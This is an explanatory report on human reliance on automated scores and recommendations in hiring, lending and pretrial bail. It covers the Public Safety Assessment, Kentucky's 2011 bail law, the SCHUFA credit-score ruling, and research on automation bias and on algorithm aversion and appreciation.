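# Human reliance on automated judgements in hiring, lending and bail, and how to test it before deployment

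## How automated judgements enter hiring, lending and bail

Employers, banks and courts use software to estimate, from facts about a job applicant, would-be borrower or defendant, how that person will turn out. The software often applies a rule to this prediction to produce a recommendation, such as reject, approve or release. Any automated output that names or implies an action about a person is a machine verdict. A human, the decider, usually has formal authority over the final decision about the person judged. A recruiter can interview an applicant ranked near the bottom, and a judge can release a defendant despite a recommendation of cash bail. Decisions that depart from the recommendation are overrides.

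Reliance is how much a tool's output changes a person's decision, so it can only arise where a person decides something. The three fields differ in how much people decide. Judges make every bail decision. Banks mainly send their analysts the loan applications that the software cannot settle. In hiring, the UK regulator has found that the software often decides alone, although many employers believe that their recruiters decide.

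### Hiring

Suppose 400 people apply for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The employer's software extracts job titles, dates, qualifications and skills from each résumé, compares them with the job description and assigns a suitability score. The recruiter sees the applicants listed in order of score. If she has one eight-hour day to draw up the shortlist, she has an average of 72 seconds per application, though she will probably not divide the time evenly. If she stops after reading the top 40, the other 360 applicants are rejected on their scores alone.

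The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Algorithms in the hiring room*, describes a typical sequence of automated résumé screening, then tests, then video interviews in which candidates record answers without a live interviewer. An applicant can receive several scores before anyone reads the application.

The employer determines what these scores predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, points out that somebody has to define a "good" employee before software can look for one. A good employee might be the person who sells the most, or the one who is never late. Judging people by punctuality counts against those who live far from work, who may be poorer, however well they do the job. An employer can also train the software on past selections, in which case it predicts whom earlier recruiters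 would have picked. A British medical school did this with its admission files in the 1980s, and the program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

For its report *Recruitment rewired*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the regulator concluded that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered to take part, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common this is across the UK. It does show that an employer's own description is poor evidence of whether a person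 or a tool makes the decision.

### Lending

Loan applications follow a more orderly route. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin interviewed people who work in German lending, and its *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) follows an application through the bank. Front-desk staff take the application and help the customer avoid mistakes. Software then analyses income, credit history, existing debts and repayment behaviour. Outside credit bureaus usually perform this initial check, and the bank's own model uses their scores to calculate the risk that the borrower will fail to repay (default).

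The result appears as a traffic light. Green means immediate approval and red means immediate rejection. Yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and makes the final decision. For illustration, a bank might approve applicants with an estimated default risk below 3%, reject those above 10% and refer the rest to an analyst. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority over green or red cases. They can sometimes start an exception. One adviser told HIIG about parents on parental leave who he thought would never get a mortgage, until a caseworker told him to process their application manually.

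Loan officers' reliance on the score can therefore explain only some lending decisions. Suppose that a bank refers one application in five to analysts, who would have decided a quarter of those differently had they not seen the score. Seeing the score then changed 5% of all decisions. Another 80% depend on where the bank set its bands, so training analysts would not change them. Studies of loan officers also cover an unusual group of applicants, since the yellow band holds those about whom the model is least informative. Findings from that band may not apply to applicants whom the model would approve or reject outright.

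HIIG found that most current automated procedures in this field follow fixed if-then rules, and that adaptive AI is not yet widely used to judge creditworthiness.

### Bail

In the United States, an arrested person usually comes before a court within 24 to 72 hours. Safety and Justice Challenge's *Changing the Initial Appearance Process in Three Sites* (2025) reports that over 10 million people are booked into jail each year. At the first appearance, a judge typically decides whether the defendant goes free while the case is pending, and on what terms. The simplest form of release requires a promise to return to court, and is known as release on one's own recognizance or, in Wisconsin, a signature bond. Cash bail requires the defendant to deposit money before being released.

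Judges make bail decisions quickly. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, watched hearings in four Illinois counties in 2022, almost all of which lasted between 4 and 6 minutes. Judges gave no reason for between 49% and 88% of their decisions, depending on the county. When judges in Cook County mentioned something specific to the case, they most often cited the defendant's risk score or parole or probation status. After Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023, hearings in which the state sought detention had a median length of 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county, while other hearings stayed short. Utah has no hearing at this stage. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges there log into an online system and decide from the charges, a police officer's sworn statement of a paragraph or two, any criminal history search they choose to run and, in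 some cases, a risk score.

That score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed. It is a points system that anyone can work out by hand, although the official rules require courts to automate the scoring. Its nine factors cover age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. The PSA uses them to make three separate predictions about the period before trial: failure to appear in court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A failure to appear means that the defendant missed a court date and the court issued a warrant or similar order. A new arrest is not quite the same as a new crime, because an arrest depends on the police making one.

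In this example, police arrest a 21-year-old for theft. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year, and he has never served a sentence. The points below follow *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool.

| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
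|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result on the report | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

The PSA produces two six-point scores, and local officials draw up a grid that turns them into a recommendation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the grid that Dane County, Wisconsin, used during a trial of the tool. The violence flag, extradition and certain serious charges led to cash bail automatically. Otherwise, the grid recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or more, as it would for our defendant. If he had been 23, he would have had two fewer points, scored 4 for a new arrest and been recommended a signature bond.

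The same scores have different consequences elsewhere. In California, *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from Calaveras County's Superior Court and Probation Department, puts the 21-year-old at release Level 2 and the 23-year-old at Level 1, on a grid where Level 3 is the highest. The grid also prints success rates next to the scores, giving the younger man a 73% chance of appearing in court and a 55% chance of avoiding arrest. He is therefore more likely than not to avoid arrest, which is easy to miss in a score of 5 out of 6.

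In Dane County, court staff calculated the scores, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judge also always had a police affidavit, and that sometimes the defence lawyer described the defendant's job, family and years in the area, and sometimes the prosecutor added details about the arrest or earlier offences. The judge was free to accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

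Presentation also varies. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) shows New Jersey's grid, which runs from green for the least restrictive conditions to red for the most restrictive. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* advises courts not to use red cells because they overstate the chance of failure. Experiments can show whether adding a recommendation to a score changes decisions.

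The recommendation that reaches a judge may also contain more than the tool's output. Official guidance keeps detention out of the grid, which only matches people to conditions of release. Yet *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) reports that pretrial officers in a large county in the southeastern United States recommended detention for 78% of 8,486 people. The officers had the PSA available, but the recommendations were their own. Judges followed them in 53% of cases, a figure that measures agreement with the officers rather than with the PSA.

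### Thresholds, errors and missing outcomes

A threshold is the value at which the recommended action changes, such as the score of 5 in Dane County. Wherever it is set, the tool makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the tool marks as a bad risk who would have done well. A false negative is a person it passes who then does badly. For bail, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2024) counts unnecessary cash bail as a false positive and a signature bond followed by a new offence as a false negative.

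The table shows invented results for 1,000 loan applicants at a bank with a single threshold and no band for referral.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 30 | 750 |
| Declined | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The bank makes 210 errors: 180 false positives and 30 false negatives. If it relaxes the threshold and approves another 100 people, of whom 85 would repay and 15 would default, false positives fall to 95 and false negatives rise to 45, for a total of 140. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. If *c* is the harm of refusing a good borrower, as a fraction of the harm of a default, the total harm is 30 + 180*c* under the strict threshold and 45 + 95*c* under the relaxed one. The relaxed threshold does less harm whenever *c* is above 15/85, or about 0.18. A bank that counts only its own lost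 profit may put *c* below that figure, while an applicant who was refused would probably put it higher.

The bank cannot see any of this in its records, because they contain only the first row of the table. They show 30 defaults among 750 loans (4%) before the change and 45 among 850 (5.3%) after it, so the new policy looks worse even though it makes a third fewer errors. Outcomes are visible only for people who were hired, lent to or released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. An employer doesn't learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a lender doesn't learn whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A court doesn't learn whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed an offence if released.

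In bail cases, the judge's order does not settle who stays in jail. Some defendants pay cash bail and leave. Others are granted release on their own recognizance but remain in custody on different charges. Courts therefore see some outcomes after a cash bail order, but not what the same people would have done without it.

An experiment can recover some of the missing information about how defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. In Dane County, the judge received the PSA printout only when the case number ended in an even digit, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the number who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble is 620 without the printout and 640 with it. The printout must then have reduced the number of people given unnecessary cash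 bail by 20, sampling error aside. Imai shows that this method gives the change in these false positives but not their level, so the number could have fallen from 200 to 180 or from 90 to 70. The method also requires that the printout affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

### How widely each kind of tool is in use

The best counts are for bail, but they are incomplete. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists four states that have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah), along with many counties and cities elsewhere, and reports hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. These figures come from the tool's own support organisation, but Imai and colleagues, who ran the Utah trial with some funding from Arnold Ventures, also say that dozens of jurisdictions use it. For pretrial tools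 of all kinds, an undated tally on a campaign website, *Where are PRAI being used?*, found that 11 whole states and 178 counties in other states used one of the common national instruments. Scholarly counts exist for single states. The UNC School of Government's *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina* found that eighteen counties had reported using a risk assessment. There seems to be no official national figure for the share of defendants scored by such tools.

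For hiring, official statistics cover business use of AI in general. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8%, which could include screening résumés or sorting customers' emails. These figures also count firms, so a small workshop has the same weight as an employer with 50,000 applicants a year. Most of the higher figures in circulation come from companies that sell recruitment services, and they often measure opinion. For example, Browne Jacobson repeats a LinkedIn figure that 89% of recruiters agree that AI shortens the time to fill a vacancy, but this doesn't show how many of them use it to reject people.

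Lending has used scores the longest of the three fields but has the least public information about them. HIIG gives no figure for the share of applications that German banks decide on a green or red score alone, and there appears to be no official or scholarly count for consumer credit as a whole. People outside the banks therefore can't tell in what share of loan decisions an officer's reliance on the score could affect the outcome.

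## Prediction, recommendation and decision

The 21-year-old in the bail example has the same scores in Dane County as in Calaveras County, but the counties' grids lead to different recommendations. The scores are predictions, which estimate how likely an outcome is. A recommendation is the action that a rule, such as a county's grid, assigns to a prediction.

A decision is the act that settles what happens next, such as the judge's order. Court records can show that a prediction was wrong, at least for defendants who were released, but judging a recommendation also requires weighing the harm done by each kind of mistake. Whether a 45% chance of arrest justifies cash bail depends on that weighing.

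In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) express this value judgement as a formula. Let *a* be the harm of jailing someone who would have attended court and committed no offence, and *b* the harm of releasing someone who then misses court or commits an offence. Expected harm is lowest if the judge releases everyone whose risk is no higher than *a*/(*a* + *b*). The cut-off is therefore 25% for an official who thinks a bad release is three times as harmful as a needless detention, and 10% for one who thinks it is nine times as harmful.

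Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 defendants into 500 at low risk (5%), 300 at moderate risk (20%) and 200 at high risk (40%). With a cut-off of 25%, it recommends release without money bail for 800 people, and with a cut-off of 10%, for only 500. Moving the cut-off changes 300 recommendations without changing any predictions, so an audit of the tool's accuracy would find no difference between the two versions. Assuming a recommendation shifts decisions by 15 percentage points, judges would treat 45 of those 300 people differently.

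### Four settings

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) arranges decision systems by how much they depend on an algorithm. The examples in the table come from the places already described and from Kentucky, where she did her study.

| What the decider receives | Who or what decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic information | A person | Dane County's judge in odd-numbered cases |
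| A prediction | A person | Kentucky judges before June 2011 |
| A prediction and a recommendation | A person | Kentucky judges after June 2011; Dane County's judge in even-numbered cases |
| Nothing, as there is no decider | A rule | Green and red loan applications in Germany |

Studies that find algorithms better than judges usually compare the top row with the bottom row, but few courts are choosing between those two. Field studies mostly compare people who have no algorithmic information with people who have some. The Dane County trial did this, so it can measure only the combined effect of the scores and the recommendation. To separate the two effects, a study would have to compare decision-makers who see a prediction with decision-makers who see the same prediction plus a recommendation.

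### The Kentucky law of 2011

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In the period Albright studied, a court officer interviewed each arrested person, worked out a score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge heard about the person and the alleged offence, and decided bail in a few minutes.

The score came from twelve yes-or-no questions and ran from 0 to 24. Officers told judges only the level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, which was moderate. If he also had no job or other means of support, he scored 14, which was high.

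A state law, House Bill 463, took effect on June 8, 2011. It did not change the scoring but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

The legislature set a much higher cut-off than judges' existing practice implied. About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of all cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching that practice would have covered scores below 4, whereas the law covered scores below 14.

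She used court records to study the first bail decision in each of more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have changed the mix of people coming before judges, so she left those offences out.

Her first method, differences-in-differences, compares how decisions changed for people at low or moderate risk, who got a new recommendation in June 2011, and for people at high risk, who did not. If nothing else affected the groups differently, the change in the high-risk group shows how decisions for the others would have changed without the law. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, a relative increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

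The method depends on the two groups having followed parallel trends before the law. Albright found no sign that the trends differed, but Kentucky had changed its scoring in March 2011, so she had less than three months of data from before the law. A slow divergence would not show up in so short a period.

Her second method, differences-in-discontinuities, uses only cases near a cut-off. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but after the law only the first had a recommendation for release. A simple comparison of the two would mislead, because they also had different labels, and people just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap between the two groups before the law from the gap after it. The first row of the table gives this calculation. The second row covers the boundary between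 low and moderate risk, where the law recommended the same thing on both sides.

| Boundary | Gap in release without money bail, before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges released 16% of people with a score of 14 without money bail, so the 6.2 points are an increase of about 40%. The second row also shows that a prediction can have a large effect without any recommendation. After the law, being labelled "low" instead of "moderate" gave people with nearly the same score an advantage of about 10 points.

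The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. This complicates both results, because some of the change might come from judges who were hearing the prediction for the first time.

Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges had already used the risk labels before the law. Only the label differs at that boundary, so the gap there should have been the same before and after the law if judges had always used the labels. It was 7.9 points before and 9.9 after, so she concluded that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). In the other 20%, the label was also new at the boundary between moderate and high risk, where its effect could have been anything from zero to 8.1 points. She therefore subtracted up to 1.6 points (a fifth of 8.1), which left an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points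 for the recommendation itself, or an increase of 30–40%.

This range is less certain than it looks because it depends on the assumptions that judges used the labels equally often at both boundaries, and that judges who had ignored the labels would respond like those who had not. It is also calculated as if each estimated gap were exact, although the gaps from before the law are based on few cases. The figure has fallen as Albright revised the paper. Albright's draft of March 2024 gave 50% for marginal cases, and a working-paper version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* gave 40%.

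In absolute terms, the relative increase of 30–40% means that judges released only about five or six more people without money bail for every 100 defendants near the cut-off. If that figure held for all 300 moderate-risk defendants in the invented example, judges would treat between 14 and 19 of them differently, instead of 45.

As a further check, Albright looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. A judge could tell from the phone call that they were low risk, so hearing the word "low" should have added almost nothing. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is the more convincing of the two adjustments because it doesn't depend on estimating how many judges had used the labels. It still depends on the comparison with high-risk defendants over a short period before the law.

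Evidence from two other settings supports the same conclusion. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on sentencing guidelines, in which officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges gave longer sentences when the mistake raised the recommendation and shorter ones when it lowered it, although the mistake contained no information about the offender. She also cites Hausman (2024) on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by 50% after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed solely to removing the recommendations.

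### Changed beliefs or reduced blame

Albright compares two explanations for why a recommendation would change a judge's decision. The first is that it changes what the judge believes about the defendant. The second is that the judge can share the blame for a bad release with whoever wrote the recommendation, so a mistake would harm her less.

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant will get into trouble if released, and that she would then receive 10 units of criticism. Her expected loss from releasing him is 2. If her expected loss from setting money bail is 1.5, she sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and she expects only 6 units of criticism if he gets into trouble, because she followed the recommendation. She still puts his risk at 20%, but her expected loss from releasing him falls to 1.2, so she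 releases him.

The two explanations predict different things in Kentucky. The recommendation followed mechanically from the risk level, so a judge who knew the level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If only her beliefs about the defendant mattered, her decisions should have stayed the same. They changed, even for plainly low-risk defendants, which favours the second explanation.

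Albright has no measure of blame, so her results do not show that blame was the cost that changed. Her evidence on it is anecdotal, such as reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Judges may also have thought that the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. A version of the first explanation is also still possible. "Moderate" is a relative label with no probability attached, so a judge could have inferred from the recommendation that moderate-risk defendants were safer than she had assumed. This is less plausible for people with no risk factors, but it could account for part of the effect in the moderate group. Albright is more cautious about the mechanism in the paper's current abstract, where she writes that recommendations change "the cost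 of certain decisions" and no longer mentions liability.

McLaughlin and Spiess developed a similar idea mathematically. In their model, the judge treats the recommendation as the default and suffers an extra penalty for going against it and being wrong. The penalty could be an audit or public criticism. It could also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a bad result after departing from the default may feel like a loss.

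The earlier judge considers a bad release three times as harmful as a needless detention, so she should release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. If the tool recommends detention and she faces an extra penalty of 2 for a bad release, her cut-off becomes 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. She now detains people whose risk she puts between 17% and 25%, whom she would release if she considered only the harm to the defendant and the public. Her risk estimate already reflects any information in the recommendation, so the lower cut-off is in addition to any change in belief.

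The loss is greatest where the judge has information that the tool lacks. For example, she may have heard a good explanation for a missed court date and lowered her estimate to 20%. With the penalty, she detains the defendant anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the designer can reduce this loss by issuing the recommendation that carries a penalty for overriding it less often, or by adding a neutral "don't know" for cases where the prediction is uncertain. Where people read a recommendation into the score itself, withholding the score in borderline cases can improve decisions, even though the judge then has less information. These results come from a model, and a designer would have to test them on real judges.

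The model also allows for a penalty for being too strict when the tool recommends release, but judges in Kentucky probably didn't face one. A judge is penalised for needless strictness only if somebody finds out about it, and a defendant who stays in jail can't show that he would have behaved well. Albright's version fits better, because in it the recommendation protects judges from criticism for bad releases, which everyone can see.

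The two papers also differ on whether following the recommendation more closely is bad. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, the judge and the designer agree about how harmful each mistake is, so the extra penalty can only distort the judge's decisions. Kentucky's legislature, however, evidently disagreed with the state's judges about how often to require money bail. Judges who released more people because they feared criticism less may have come closer to what the legislature wanted. Whether that was an improvement depends on who had weighed the harms correctly, the legislature or the judges, and the bail data can't show that.

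### Effects on release, and over time

Megan Stevenson had earlier studied the effects of the same law as a whole, without separating the recommendation from the new duty to consider the risk level, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed the bail they set considerably, but that the share of defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges went back to their earlier habits. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

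This is compatible with Albright's result, because she measured the first bail order, not who stayed in jail. Suppose a judge releases 31 of every 100 defendants without money bail before the law and 46 after it. If 12 of the extra 15 would have paid their bail anyway, only three more people go home. The other 12 keep their money, but the jail population hardly changes. Judges in Kentucky could also revise an order if the defendant hadn't paid within 24 hours, so some of those who couldn't pay might have been released a day later even without the law.

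The fading is harder to reconcile with a single figure for the effect of a recommendation. Albright's 15-point estimate is an average over the two years after the law, which could combine a larger effect at the start with a smaller one at the end. A trial of only a few weeks would have measured the judges' behaviour before they went back to their old habits.

The average also combines different groups of defendants. In slides on the Kentucky study, Albright reported that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The 2025 paper does not include this result.

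### When the score is the decision

The definitions above treat a prediction and a decision as separate, with a person or a rule between them. A German credit case shows that little can separate the two in practice.

SCHUFA is a credit bureau that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused someone a loan based on negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau what data it held on them and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

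EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, made such a decision when it produced a credit score. The German court that heard the complaint observed that lenders refuse a consumer loan in almost every case where the score is too low. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that applicants might otherwise get no explanation from anyone. The bureau would not owe them one because it had decided nothing, and the lender would usually be unable to give one because it did not know how the score worked.

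The ruling uses "decision" in a wider sense than this reference does. SCHUFA's score is a prediction, because it estimates the chance of repayment and proposes no action. The lender adds a cut-off, which turns a low score into an implied recommendation to refuse. If staff always refuse applicants below the cut-off, the lender's rule determines the decision, even if an employee signs the letter. The Court had good reason to hold the bureau responsible, since only the bureau could explain the score. But for studying reliance, calling the score a decision would obscure the lender's value judgement in choosing the cut-off. The lender could lower the cut-off and approve more people without any change to SCHUFA's formula.

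It is also difficult to tell from records alone how much a lender relies on a score. Suppose staff at a bank review 1,000 applications with scores below the cut-off and approve five. They may have followed the score, or they may have read each file and agreed with it 995 times, and the bank's records would look the same either way. The score changed at least 145 decisions if the same staff would have approved 150 of those applications without seeing it, but it may have changed none if they would have approved only five.

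## When reliance on a verdict becomes a vulnerability

The bank in the last example could not tell from its records whether staff had relied on the score or simply agreed with it. Researchers separate the two by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and then asking again. They calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

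If a loan officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, sees a model's estimate of 20% and settles on 14%, she has moved 4 of the 10 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so her weight on advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she ignored the model and 1 if she adopted its estimate. For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is how often people who initially disagree with a tool switch to its recommendation.

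Giving a tool's advice a lot of weight may be good, depending on how accurate the advice is. Over-reliance means following the tool where it is wrong and the decider could have done better, and under-reliance means departing from it where it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, which people can show without much trust in the tool. A recruiter may distrust a ranking and still stop reading after the top 40 because she has run out of time. Reliance becomes a cognitive vulnerability when a person tends to let a verdict influence her decisions more than its value as evidence justifies, or in the wrong cases.

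### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its reliability warrants and to neglect contrary information. It leads to two kinds of error. A loan officer makes an error of commission if she refuses an applicant because of a low score, even though the file shows that the credit bureau confused him with someone else. A judge makes an error of omission if he overlooks a threat described in the police affidavit because the risk report has no violence flag.

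*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives more of the results. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and responded to 100 events by pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and displayed what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

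The aid failed 12 times, missing six events and giving a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. The table gives the average number of events that each group handled correctly, with some entries calculated by subtraction from Skitka's figures.

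| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, students with the aid scored five points higher than students without it. According to the published paper's abstract, the unaided students outperformed the others, but they did so on the 12 events where the aid failed. If the aided students had handled those 12 events as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95. Over-reliance therefore lowered their score by about six points, less than they gained from the aid on the other 88 events.

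On average, the students underrated the aid. They thought it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Commission errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered these questions at the end, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour after the fact.

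Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring a tool less closely than its reliability warrants. It concerns attention, whereas automation bias also covers people who see the contrary evidence and discount it. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that even the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause, and that the usual remedies of training and new procedures do not address all the causes. Requiring a loan officer to open the file will help if she wasn't looking at it, but not if she looks and believes the score anyway.

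Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. With ordinary training, they followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced this to 2.59. Telling students they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction. None of the measures reduced errors of omission.

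### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Some people do the opposite and reject automated advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named this tendency and investigated one cause in five studies. In the first, 361 people used information from real business school students' applications to predict how well the students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

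The researchers split people into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

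The model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 22 percentiles compared with 27. But people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the four studies with a comparison group, even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

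Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

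Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied advice from algorithms whose past errors people had not seen. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then advised them all that it was 163 pounds and let them revise their guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the people who relied more on the advice made better guesses. Experiments on song rankings and romantic attraction produced similar gaps. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer the human advice.

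Logg and colleagues also repeated one of the forecasting tasks from *Algorithm Aversion* without showing anyone past results. When choosing between a model and another participant, 88% chose the model, but only 66% chose it over their own forecast. The two sets of findings are compatible because people tend to favour a model until they see it make mistakes, and favour it less when it competes with their own judgement.

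People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it almost completely. They gave it an average weight of only 0.34, compared with 0.24 for advice from a single person. Professional experience did not correct this under-reliance. When Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public, the professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts after algorithmic advice were less accurate than the public's.

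Because of the selective labels problem, a bank sees the bad loans that its model recommended but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid. If people lose confidence in a model mainly by seeing its mistakes, loan officers may grow wary of "approve" while continuing to trust "reject". None of these experiments tested that. When Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's past forecasts, they gave the true result for each one, and Logg and colleagues showed no past results.

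Selective adherence means following a tool when it agrees with one's prior view and overriding it when it does not. An assessment that reports only an average acceptance rate can miss it. Suppose a recruiter accepts 95% of a tool's rejections of applicants from universities she has never heard of, but only 65% of its rejections of applicants from universities she admires. If the two groups are the same size, she accepts 80% of the rejections overall, which looks like moderate reliance.

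### When each tendency appears

Medical research offers the closest thing to a general estimate of automation bias among professionals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies across medicine in which people abandoned a correct judgement for a system's wrong one at rates of 6–11%. It also cites a meta-analysis in which incorrect computer advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

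In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked without help, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved overall performance, but experts gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the system.

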